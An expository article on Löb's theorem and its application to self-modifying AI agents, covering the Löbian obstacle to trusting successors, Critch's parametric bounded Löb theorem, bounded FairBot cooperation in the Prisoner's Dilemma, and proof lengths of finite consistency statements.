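# Löb's theorem and self-trust in bounded and probabilistic agents

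## What stops a proof-based agent from trusting a copy of itself?

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is about what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. It implies that no consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true.

For decades the theorem interested mainly logicians and philosophers. Then *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applied it to a hypothetical AI system that acts only after proving that the action will achieve its goal. If such a system builds another system or rewrites its own code, the resulting agent is called its *successor*. The system cannot approve even a successor that reasons exactly as it does, because it would first have to prove that its own proof system is reliable, which the theorem rules out. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*.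 It prevents *tiling*, in which agents of a given design approve successors of the same design, which approve further ones, like a pattern repeating across a floor.

Real machines have limited time and memory, and most of their conclusions are only probable. Either fact might weaken or remove the obstacle, and much of the later research is about whether it does.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

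A formal theory has a precise language, a list of axioms and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it. The standard example of a formal theory is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and induction on the whole numbers. The notation T ⊢ φ means that the theory T proves the sentence φ.

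Peano arithmetic has no words for proofs or sentences, only for numbers. Kurt Gödel got round this in 1931 by giving every sentence and every proof a numerical code. "Some number codes a proof of φ" then becomes a statement of arithmetic, though a very long one. Logicians abbreviate it as □φ and read it "φ is provable". Löb picked out three properties of □, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists for Peano arithmetic and which stronger theories of the usual kind share:

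- (a) If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. When T has a proof, T can also verify that the proof exists.
- (b) T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). T can verify that provable sentences combine in the normal way.
- (c) T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is property (a), proved inside T.

The list does not include □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ". The collection of all sentences of this form, one for every φ, is the *soundness schema* of T. When T is Peano arithmetic, every sentence in the schema is true, because everything that Peano arithmetic proves about the whole numbers is true. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove all of them. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Then □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to "T does not prove a contradiction", which means that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove that sentence.

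Löb's theorem covers all the other sentences too: if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. The proof needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's coding makes it possible to construct, for any φ, a sentence L for which T proves

L ↔ (□L → φ).

In words, L amounts to "if L is provable, then φ". The argument then runs as follows.

1. T ⊢ L → (□L → φ). This is one half of the equivalence.
2. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → φ)), by (a).
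3. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ), by using (b) twice.
4. T ⊢ □L → □□L, by (c).
5. T ⊢ □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. Now suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ. With line 5 this gives T ⊢ □L → φ.
7. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T ⊢ L.
8. T ⊢ □L, by (a).
9. T ⊢ φ, from lines 6 and 8.

Only line 6 uses the assumption. The earlier lines hold for any φ, including false ones, and adding a single instance of the soundness schema is enough to prove φ. When φ is ⊥, the theorem reduces to Gödel's result that a theory proving its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

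*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) restates this in terms of trust. One theory trusts another about φ when it proves "if the other theory proves φ, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, a theory trusts itself about φ only when it can already prove φ, so the trust adds nothing. For example, Peano arithmetic can prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

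Set theory gives a clear example of the missing step. ZFC, the standard axiom system for sets, has infinitely many axioms, but any one proof uses only finitely many of them, so ZFC is consistent if every finite subset of its axioms is. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that ZFC proves that every finite subset has a consistency proof in ZFC. But to prove its own consistency this way, ZFC would have to infer "this subset is consistent" from "there is a proof that this subset is consistent" for all finite subsets at once, and it has no general rule that allows this inference.

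Adding the soundness schema of T to T as axioms doesn't solve the problem either. The resulting theory is stronger and has proofs that T lacked, which the added axioms don't cover. Rewording the axioms to cover the enlarged theory itself makes that theory inconsistent, because by Löb's theorem it then proves every sentence.

### The 2013 model

The model has a parent agent, a goal G and a list of actions. Write D(b) for "the successor performs action b".

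1. The parent reasons in a theory T. It takes an action only after proving in T that the action is acceptable, and building the successor is one of the actions open to it.
2. The successor is a program that looks for proofs in a theory S. It performs b only after finding an S-proof of D(b) → G, "if I perform b, the goal is achieved". Doing nothing counts as harmless.
3. The parent reads the successor's code. It can see that no motor moves until the proof checker has accepted a proof, so T ⊢ D(b) → □ₛ(D(b) → G) for every action b, where □ₛ means "provable in S".
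4. To approve the successor, the parent needs T ⊢ D(b) → G for every action b.

Step 3 is an ordinary fact about a program, the kind that software verification routinely establishes. Getting from step 3 to step 4 requires the sentence □ₛ(D(b) → G) → (D(b) → G), an instance of the soundness schema of S. If T proves that sentence, the rest is easy. Suppose the successor performs b. Then it has found a proof that b leads to G. By soundness, b does lead to G, so the goal is achieved.

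If the successor is a copy of the parent, S is the same theory as T. By Löb's theorem, T then proves the required instance for b only if T already proves D(b) → G. The parent would therefore have to prove, for each action the successor might take, that the action would achieve the goal. Knowing that the successor checks proofs before acting would not help it do this.

Suppose an action d would be disastrous. The successor will refrain from d as long as T contains no proof that d leads to G, but the parent cannot prove in T that no such proof exists. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so showing that T fails to prove even one sentence would show that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. The parent can therefore verify that the successor acts only when a proof checker accepts a proof, but not that the checker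 will never accept a proof that d leads to G.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spells out the inference one would like a parent agent to make about its successor: the successor reasons as I do, and "my own reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound as well". People often reason like this about competent colleagues, but an agent that could do so in formal logic would be inconsistent.

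In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) attributed the difficulty to the parent having to affirm every judgement that its successor might ever make. Weaver compared this with the easier problem of accepting another agent's judgement that a particular action is permissible. The problem remains hard if the successor can act on its own conclusions, but Weaver observed that it reduces to the easier one if the successor may think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this restriction could mean a limit on which parts of its code it may rewrite.

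An agent has the same problem with its own past proofs. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of the open problems discussed at a MIRI workshop, describes an agent that has run short of memory and writes its theorems in a notebook. A week later it finds φ in the notebook. It knows that it writes down only what it has proved, so it can conclude □φ. But it cannot conclude φ from this, so it must prove φ again.

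One possible fix is a looser rule for action, under which an action x passes if it is safe or if the agent can prove that x passes. This rule permits every action, though its second condition sounds like a way to credit work that another agent has already done. The rule makes "if it is provable that x passes, then x passes" true by definition, so the agent can prove that sentence for any x. Löb's theorem then gives a proof that x passes, even though the agent has checked nothing about x.

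### A chain of weakening theories

The parent can approve a successor without difficulty if the successor uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with the soundness schema of Tₙ. A parent that reasons in T₁ has the soundness schema it needs to complete the step from 3 to 4 for a successor that reasons in T₀.

Each approved successor must use a weaker theory than its parent, one that lacks some of the parent's theorems. If the parent's theory T proves the soundness schema of the successor's theory S, then T proves that S is consistent. If S could prove everything T proves, S would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent S.

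Some of the theorems that a parent can prove and its successor cannot are about concrete subjects such as games, rather than consistency. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching creature that keeps growing new ones, and every way of playing eventually wins. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but it cannot prove the single statement that covers all heights. A theory that adds the soundness of Peano arithmetic, in a somewhat stronger form that also applies to formulas with a free variable, can prove that statement. A parent using this theory can therefore prove that the player always wins, whatever the hydra's height, but a successor it approves that is limited to Peano arithmetic cannot.

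The weaker theories also run out. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can have a successor with T₉₉, which can have one with T₉₈, and so on. The hundredth successor has T₀, and the sequence contains no weaker theory for it to pass on.

Starting from a stronger theory does not solve this, even if the sequence is extended to infinite positions. Logicians extend it along the *ordinals*, which continue the counting numbers past the finite. The first infinite ordinal is ω, and T_ω contains everything provable in any of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. After it come T_ω₊₁, T_ω₊₂ and so on. An agent with T_ω can prove the soundness schema of every Tₙ with finite n, but not its own. So when it builds a successor, it must choose a particular finite n, however large, and the countdown proceeds from there as before. An agent that starts from T_ω₊₁ can give its successor T_ω, which adds only one generation. Every descending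 sequence of ordinals stops after finitely many steps, so a designer can make the line of trusted successors as long as he likes, but not endless.

### Why the parent cannot just check each action

Löb's theorem leaves the parent one way to approve an equally strong successor, which is to prove D(b) → G separately for every action b that the successor might take. This is sensible if the successor is simple and faces few situations.

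Checking a successor's every action in advance stops being sensible when the successor is supposed to be more capable than the parent. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a parent able to check what its successor would do in every scenario would already know all the successor's choices, so the successor would not be smarter in any useful sense. The *Vingean principle* therefore requires that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named it after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to foresee what a greater intelligence would do. In the logical model, the parent may prove statements that begin "for every action the successor takes" by reasoning about how the successor selects actions, but it may not work out in advance which actions the successor will select.

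Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difference with two military machines. Existing verification techniques could show that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement. An artificial general running a whole war would have far more freedom and would devise strategies its designers had never considered, so a list of approved moves would be useless. One would instead want to verify how the general makes decisions.

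Standard decision theory does not provide a method for this either. Backward induction, the textbook way to plan over several steps, starts from the last decision, finds the best choice in every situation that could arise there, and then moves one step earlier. By the time it reaches the present, it has settled every future choice. Accordingly, in the abstract of a technical report announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares said that expected-utility maximization as commonly used fails to reflect the Vingean principle. Proof was an attractive replacement because a proof can cover infinitely many cases without checking each one. But because of Löb's theorem, a proof-based agent reasoning about its equal must go back to checking cases one at a time.

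### What the model was for

None of this is a prediction that AI systems will find themselves unable to self-improve. Yudkowsky's post announcing *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* called the paper's content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He defended it by comparison with chess. A procedure that plays perfect chess given infinite computing power is a long way from Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. But somebody who could not describe even the infinite procedure would be confused about what playing chess involves, and would have little hope of building a practical player. Yudkowsky thought that stable self-modification was in a similar state and said that he could not be certain of the analogy. In reply to sceptics he also allowed that work on the obstacle might turn out to be shallow, and that people able to build advanced AI might resolve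 it as a side effect of something else. (Whether the obstacle comes from the way the model describes an agent is a separate dispute.)

Yudkowsky took proof seriously because errors accumulate. Suppose that each rewrite carries an independent 1 per cent chance of corrupting the agent's goals. After a hundred rewrites the chance that the goals are still intact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and after five hundred it is below 1 per cent. Testing on sample problems leaves some such risk at every step, whereas if a proof system's axioms are true, the hundredth proof is as reliable as the first. Yudkowsky confined the argument to certain kinds of self-modification, at early stages, inside the highly predictable environment of a computer chip. In the abstract that MIRI published, Fallenstein and Soares wrote that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but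 that proof appeared to be the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways around the obstacle for agents with unlimited computation by giving each agent a qualified form of trust in the next. In one construction, the trust holds while an unspecified number, which counts the remaining steps, stays above zero. They thought these methods only partially addressed the underlying puzzles. *Vingean Reflection* describes one of the failures, in which an agent is so confident that its future self will achieve the goal that it puts the task off forever.

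The model assumes that agents can search through proofs of any length and that they act only on what they have proved with certainty. The 2013 paper discussed both idealizations but did not remove them. A proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns, whereas new evidence can lower a probability, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left open how a self-modifying agent should decide using probabilities. Researchers have differed on whether the obstacle applies to probabilistic agents at all. Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the Gödelian difficulties carry over into early probabilistic logics. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, but add that he did not prove that such agents would tile.

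Every real prover has a *proof budget*, the maximum length of proof it can search for or write. But the □ in Löb's argument means that a proof exists, no matter how long it is.

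## Does the obstacle disappear when proofs must be short?

A program that searches only for proofs of at most k symbols always halts, because there are finitely many strings to check. In Löb's theorem, □φ means that φ has a proof, however long, and no program can determine for every φ whether □φ is true. The Löbian obstacle might therefore affect only imaginary agents with unlimited time.

Andrew Critch, then a researcher at MIRI, set out this suspicion in a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*. An infinite set can have a part as large as the whole, and an infinitely detailed picture can contain an exact copy of itself, but nothing finite can do either. Perhaps an infinite reasoner can likewise contain a fuller model of itself than any finite reasoner could. More specifically, the post argued that if an agent considers only proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, its behaviour depends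 on whether φ has a *short* proof. The sentence "if φ has a short proof, then φ" is weaker than □φ → φ, and Löb's theorem does not apply to it.

A form of the obstacle remains when proofs must be short, because Löb's theorem has a version for proofs of limited length. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* recounts that some people Critch knew expected agents limited to short proofs to behave just like unlimited ones. Critch had never seen a satisfactory proof of this and was "honestly a little suspicious", since a claim can be hard to write up because it is false. Critch (2016) then supplied a proof in the preprint *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

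### Bounded provability and the cost of checking a proof

The sentence □ₖφ means that φ has a proof of at most k symbols, a notion called *bounded provability*. Like □φ, it is a sentence of arithmetic, but a computer with enough time can always settle it by checking every candidate proof.

The limit counts symbols rather than lines. This matters because a line can be any length, so there are infinitely many three-line proofs and a program could never finish checking them. Counting symbols also means that mentioning a larger number makes a proof longer. Writing k in binary takes about lg k digits, where lg is the base-2 logarithm, so one million takes 20 digits.

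A theory can check its own proofs, but the check is usually longer than the original. Suppose T proves φ in k symbols. T can then prove □ₖφ by confirming that every step of that proof obeys the rules. This second proof has at most E(k) symbols, where E is called the *proof expansion function*. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) assume that E(k) is a constant multiple of k, because computers can check a proof in a realistic formal system in time proportional to the proof's length.

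Critch's argument relies on four properties of bounded provability:

- *Implication distribution.* T ⊢ □ₘ(φ → ψ) → (□ₙφ → □ₜψ), where t = m + n + c. Joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ, with c extra symbols for the last step.
- *Quantifier distribution.* If T proves "φ(k) for all k", then T also proves that each instance φ(k) has a proof of at most C·lg k symbols, for k of 2 or more. The general proof has a fixed length, which the constant C absorbs, and the rest is the cost of writing k.
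- *Bounded necessitation.* If T proves φ in at most k symbols, then T proves □ₖφ in at most E(k) symbols.
- *Bounded inner necessitation.* T ⊢ □ₖφ → □ₙ□ₖφ, where n = E(k). This is bounded necessitation, proved inside T.

If the proof lengths are dropped, implication distribution, bounded necessitation and bounded inner necessitation become the three properties that Löb identified. Quantifier distribution is new, and the argument needs it because the formulas in the argument contain a variable.

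Bounded inner necessitation is by far the hardest of the four properties to prove for an actual theory. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves it for Peano arithmetic with two added constants, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The first version of the paper's bounded Löb theorem assumed the property and took about 23,000 lines of code, including the definitions it needed. Proving the property took another 96,000 lines. The resulting bound is weaker than the one Critch, Dennis and Russell assumed, because E(k) is a polynomial of degree 16 instead of a multiple of k, but it is enough for the theorem.

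### The parametric bounded Löb theorem

Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, k, and let f be a computable function that sets the length limit for each k. Write □_f for "has a proof of at most f(k) symbols". The theorem states:

If T ⊢ for all k, □_f p(k) → p(k),

then there is a number k̂ such that T ⊢ for all k > k̂, p(k).

The word "parametric" refers to k, which appears both in the formula and in the length limit. The function f must also grow fast enough that, for every constant M, f(k) is greater than E(M·lg k) once k is large enough. Critch writes this condition as f(k) ≻ E(O(lg k)). If E(k) is a multiple of k, then f must outgrow every multiple of lg k, as k, √k and (lg k)² all do.

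The theorem would be false without this condition. Take f(k) = (lg k)/1000, and let p(k) be the formula k ≠ k. Any proof of p(k) has to contain p(k), which contains the numeral for k, so the proof is longer than f(k) symbols. T can prove this, so it can prove that □_f p(k) is false for all k, and therefore that □_f p(k) → p(k) for all k. The theorem would then imply that T proves k ≠ k for all large k. The definition printed by Critch and colleagues requires only that f(k) exceed *some* positive multiple of lg k. That would allow this example, so the condition has to be read as covering every positive multiple.

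T must also be able to prove that f grows this fast, as a second example shows. Let p(k) be the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction with k symbols or fewer, and let f(k) be k if p(k) is true and 0 otherwise. If T is consistent, f(k) always equals k. T can prove □_f p(k) → p(k) for all k, because if p(k) were false, f(k) would be 0, and no proof has 0 symbols. If the theorem applied, T would prove p(k) for all large k and hence its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The theorem does not apply because T cannot prove that f(k) keeps growing. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, lists "the internal domination required by Critch's bounded Löb theorem" among the things still to be established for specific proof systems. The required growth is easy to prove when f(k) is simply defined as k.

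### How the proof works

The proof follows the nine lines of Löb's argument and keeps track of lengths. It needs a second length limit, g(k), which must grow faster than every multiple of lg k but slowly enough that checking a proof of g(k) symbols takes far fewer than f(k) symbols. Let h(k) = E(g(k)) be the number of symbols that check takes. If f(k) = k and E is linear, g(k) = (lg k)² works.

Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences also works for formulas with a variable. It gives a formula ψ(k) for which T proves, in a single proof covering all k,

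ψ(k) ↔ (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)).

ψ(k) amounts to "if I have a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". Each line of the argument below holds for all k unless it gives a lower limit.

1. T ⊢ ψ(k) → (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)). This is one half of the equivalence.
2. T proves that each instance of line 1 has a proof of at most C·lg k symbols, by bounded necessitation and quantifier distribution.
3. T ⊢ □_g ψ(k) → (□_h □_g ψ(k) → □_m p(k)), where m(k) = g(k) + h(k) + C·lg k. This uses implication distribution twice, with C enlarged to cover the extra symbols.
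4. T ⊢ □_g ψ(k) → □_h □_g ψ(k), by bounded inner necessitation.
5. T ⊢ □_g ψ(k) → □_m p(k), from lines 3 and 4.
6. By the choice of g, there is a number k₁ beyond which m(k) is less than f(k). So T ⊢ □_g ψ(k) → □_f p(k) for all k > k₁.
7. The hypothesis of the theorem now gives T ⊢ □_g ψ(k) → p(k) for all k > k₁.
8. But □_g ψ(k) → p(k) is equivalent to ψ(k), so T ⊢ ψ(k) for all k > k₁.
9. Lines 1 to 8 yield an actual proof in T, with some fixed number of symbols. So T proves that each instance ψ(k) with k > k₁ has a proof of at most C′·lg k symbols, for some constant C′.
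10. Since g outgrows every multiple of lg k, there is a number k₂ beyond which C′·lg k is less than g(k). So T ⊢ □_g ψ(k) for all k greater than both k₁ and k₂.
11. Let k̂ be the larger of k₁ and k₂. Lines 7 and 10 give T ⊢ p(k) for all k > k̂.

The argument relies on two length comparisons. In line 6, f must be large enough for T to check a proof of ψ(k). In line 10, g must be large enough to allow the proof of ψ(k) itself, which gets longer as k grows because it has to mention k. Both comparisons can fail when k is small, so the theorem holds only above a threshold.

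### Why one proof has to cover every k

Suppose instead that the hypothesis covered only a single limit, such as k = 10¹⁰⁰. T can then prove □ₖφ → φ for any φ, true or false. If φ has a proof of at most 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, T proves φ and therefore the implication. If φ has no such proof, T can prove that □ₖφ is false by checking every string up to that length, and the implication follows again. If a version of Löb's theorem let T infer φ from this one implication, T would prove everything.

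Critch's original doubt was therefore partly right. When the limit on proof length is fixed, a proof of the bounded form of □φ → φ does not guarantee a proof of φ. Every sentence of that bounded form is provable, but a proof by exhaustion is extremely long, and whether a shorter one is within an agent's resources is a separate question.

The hypothesis of the parametric theorem requires much more, because a single finite proof must cover every k. Exhaustive search cannot provide such a proof, since it would have to start again for each new k. T must prove by a general argument that p(k) holds whenever p(k) has a proof within the limit.

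If p does not mention k, the theorem reduces to Löb's original theorem. Every proof has some finite length and k ranges over all lengths, so "for every k, if p has a proof of at most k symbols, then p" is equivalent to "if p is provable, then p".

The new cases are those in which p mentions k. The logician Pavel Pudlák had studied how long a theory's proofs of statements about its own bounded consistency must be. According to *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch could probably have cited that work for a quick proof, but sentences about the agents often refer to the lengths of the proofs being written about them. Most of the effort went into handling this.

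Suppose a parent agent designs a successor that acts only on proofs of at most k symbols, where k depends on how much memory the successor turns out to have. The parent wants to approve the design once, for every k. Write D(k, b) for "the successor with budget k performs action b", and let p(k) be the sentence D(k, b) → G, where G is the goal. To rely on the successor's proofs, the parent needs T to prove □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k. By the theorem, T then proves p(k) outright for every k above some k̂, so for all but the smallest budgets, the parent must still check each action itself.

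The obstacle remains even if the parent trusts only proofs much shorter than the budget. If E is linear, the theorem still applies when the parent accepts the successor's proofs only up to √k or (lg k)² symbols. The parent can avoid the obstacle by approving a successor with one particular budget, because the sentences the parent needs for that budget can be proved one at a time.

### A halting program that behaves as the theorem says

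The standard example comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Barasz and colleagues (2014) studied players that read each other's source code and reason about it in formal logic. One such player, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. As originally defined, FairBot may have to search through proofs of every length, so no computer could run it.

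FairBotₖ searches only proofs of at most k symbols, so it always halts. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

It is hard to guess what FairBotₖ does against a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only after proving that the other will, so it seems that a proof would have to contain a proof about a proof about a proof, without end, and could never fit into k symbols. Critch, Dennis and Russell presented the puzzle, under the name DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), to a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members at several talks. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 per cent guessed that the search would fail to find a proof and the program would defect.

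The two copies cooperate once k is large enough. Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the search will find it, and FairBotₖ will cooperate. The same argument from the program's code works for every k, so T can prove □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k without running any searches. The theorem, with f(k) = k, then gives a proof in T that p(k) is true for every k above some k̂.

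That proof has a fixed length. Adapting it to a particular k adds only a multiple of lg k symbols, so for large k the result fits within the limit and the search finds it. In Duclaux and colleagues' version of the theorem, p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for every k above the threshold. The argument avoids the apparent endless regress of proofs about proofs by using a single self-referential formula, ψ(k).

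The theorem applies whether the outcome is good or bad. Reversing FairBotₖ gives a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues used the same argument to show that this program defects against its own copy, so it does worse than FairBotₖ even though it seems friendlier.

FairBotₖ also shows how the same theorem can help one agent and hinder another. FairBotₖ's code makes the theorem's hypothesis true, because the program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that it will. A parent judging a successor must establish the hypothesis in some other way, because a proof that the successor's action will achieve the goal does not make the action achieve it.

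The theorem did not settle every game between agents of this kind. In 2021 Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper saying that bounded analogues of its results had yet to be proved, and the following year Critch and colleagues thought it unclear whether existing logic could prove them all. Duclaux and colleagues have since settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on the length of T's shortest proof that a search has failed, which the parametric theorem does not cover.

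### The preprint and the journal version

*A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019) is the version published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. The preprint's title also mentioned the cooperation of bounded agents. The new title accurately calls the theorem a generalization, since Löb's theorem is the case in which p does not mention k. The abstract presents the result as one about formal proof systems with limited resources, such as "formal verification software or theorem provers."

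The theorem's hypothesis also changed slightly. In the preprint it must hold for every k, but in the journal version, as Critch and colleagues restate it, it must hold only for k above some starting value, which makes the theorem easier to apply. Some programs cooperate after finding a proof of a sentence that differs slightly from p(k) and takes a few more lines to derive. When k is very small, those extra lines do not fit, and the hypothesis may fail. Critch and colleagues handle such programs by setting f(k) to half of k and starting from a k large enough for the other half to hold the extra lines.

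In both versions k̂ comes from a comparison of growth rates, and neither title nor abstract promises a value for it.

### Is k̂ an ordinary number?

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, argued that the theorem, even if correctly proved, might be useless for real programs because k̂ might not be an ordinary number.

The objection rests on a limitation of Peano arithmetic. Its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also of larger structures that contain all the ordinary numbers and further elements that come after them. Logicians call these further elements *nonstandard numbers*, and any structure in which the axioms are true a *model*. No set of axioms of this kind can exclude the nonstandard models.

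Nonstandard models also contain nonstandard proofs. Stevens imagined a sequence of statements a₀, a₁, a₂, ... in which a₀ is an axiom and each statement implies the next. An ordinary proof can reach a₂ in three steps. A nonstandard model also contains an object that counts as a proof of the statement numbered K, for a nonstandard K, although it is infinitely long when viewed from outside the model. Stevens worried that an agent reasoning in Peano arithmetic might be "working with" a model like this. If k̂ were nonstandard, the theorem would apply only to values of k that no computer could reach. FairBotₖ, run with an ordinary k, might then never find the proof it needs.

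Whether this is a real danger depends on where k̂ is chosen. The theorem is a statement of ordinary mathematics *about* T, but Stevens placed the phrase "there is a k̂" inside the model, along with the rest of the theorem. According to the theorem, there is a number k̂ for which T proves a certain sentence containing a numeral for k̂. A numeral is a finite string of digits, and nonstandard numbers have none. In the proof, k̂ comes from k₁, which depends on the functions f, g and E and the constant C, and k₂, which depends on the length of the proof in line 8, an actual string that somebody could in principle write down.

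Once T proves "p(k) for all k > k̂", nonstandard models cause no problem. The sentence is true in every model of T, and the numeral for k̂ stands for the same ordinary number in all of them, so the result covers every ordinary k above k̂. FairBotₖ lists finite strings and checks whether they are proofs, so it does not reason inside any particular model.

The objection would fail even if T proved only that *some* k̂ exists, without naming it. Everything Peano arithmetic proves is true of the ordinary numbers, so an ordinary k̂ would still have to exist. The objection would apply only to a theory that proves falsehoods about ordinary numbers.

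The Lean formalization follows the same reading. Duclaux and colleagues use separate notations for a proof's existence and for the arithmetical sentence expressing it, and their threshold is an ordinary natural number in the mathematics they use to reason about T. This means Stevens's objection fails as a point of logic, although the threshold could still be too large to be useful.

### How large is k̂?

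Nobody has calculated k̂ for any realistic proof system. Its value depends on the system's rules, how the system codes proofs as numbers, the function E, and the length of the proof that produces ψ(k). Duclaux and colleagues show that their thresholds exist but do not compute them.

By a rough calculation, k̂ depends heavily on E. Take f(k) = k, as in FairBotₖ. If E(k) is a multiple of k, both comparisons in the proof succeed once k is larger than some constant times lg k. If that constant were a million, k̂ would be about 25 million symbols, and a computer could easily store a proof of that length. If E is a polynomial of degree 16, k has to exceed something like (C′·lg k)¹⁶. Even if C′ were 1, k would have to reach about 3 × 10³². If C′ were 1,000, it would have to reach about 10⁸⁷, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. These are only the thresholds this argument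 guarantees. FairBotₖ might start cooperating with itself at a far smaller k, and a better bound on E would lower the guaranteed threshold.

Small limits on proof length change what such programs do. Critch and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, playing against an opponent that always defects. With a limit of 10 characters, the program finds nothing, because no proof of even this obvious fact is that short. They expected a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, to be more than enough in any reasonable proof language.

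For Löb's theorem in general, Levine asks how long the shortest proof of φ can be, given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols. Levine writes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants, for one standard system, would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". As a first step, Levine suggests writing two small agents in a weak proof system, running the bounded search, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

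Even a short proof can take a long time to find. The programs in Critch and colleagues' paper try strings in alphabetical order, and with 100 characters to choose from, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 50. But the theorem does not depend on the search order. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would cooperate in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjectured that two copies using a well-guided search could reach cooperation on an ordinary home computer, and left building them as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues, who call the exhaustive search finite but computationally impractical, determined their programs' behavior by proof rather than by running them.

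## How much self-trust can a bounded prover afford?

A parent agent can prove the sentences it needs if it sets a specific limit on the length of its successor's proofs. For a parent that reasons in a theory T, the simplest such sentence is Con(n), the *finite consistency statement* that no T-proof of at most n symbols derives a contradiction. If T is consistent, it proves Con(1), Con(2) and so on, one at a time. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only prevents T from proving that Con(n) holds for every n.

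Joosten (2006) notes in *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* that T can always prove Con(n) by listing the candidate proofs and checking that none proves 0 = 1. But there may be as many as 2ⁿ candidates, which is more than 10³⁰⁰ for n = 1,000. Bounded self-trust is therefore useful to an agent with a limited budget only if T has much shorter proofs of Con(n).

In an unpublished 1979 paper, the logician Harvey Friedman showed that the shortest proof of Con(n) in T has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above zero, and asked whether a number of symbols polynomial in n would be enough. Pudlák proved in the 1980s that it is enough for a wide range of theories, as he recounts in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), although the analogy with Gödel's theorem would suggest the opposite.

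### A truth definition for limited formulas

If T could define truth for all its own sentences, it could quickly prove its consistency by showing that its axioms are true, its rules of inference preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is not true. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no consistent theory of this strength can give such a definition. But T can define truth for sentences of limited *depth*, the number of logical operations nested inside one another. This is enough to prove Con(n), because a proof of n symbols cannot contain a formula deeper than n.

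Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, constructs the proof as follows.

1. Write a formula Trₙ that defines truth for formulas of depth up to n. The definition works upwards from simple formulas: "φ and ψ" is true if φ and ψ are both true, and so on. If each level mentioned the level below it twice, the formula would double in length n times, so Pudlák words it to mention the lower level only once.
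2. Prove that every axiom of depth up to n is true according to Trₙ, and that every rule of inference preserves truth. The length of these proofs is a polynomial in n.
3. Let θ(x) be the statement "every formula that has a proof of at most x symbols, and of depth at most n, is true according to Trₙ". Step 2 yields θ(0) and "if θ(x), then θ(x + 1)". Applying the second of these n times yields θ(n).
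4. According to Trₙ, 0 = 1 is not true. So no proof of at most n symbols ends in 0 = 1.

Each n needs its own truth definition, which gets longer as n grows. A single formula that worked for every n would be a full truth definition, which Tarski proved impossible. The method therefore gives a separate proof for each n, not one proof covering all n, so it does not satisfy the hypothesis of the parametric bounded Löb theorem.

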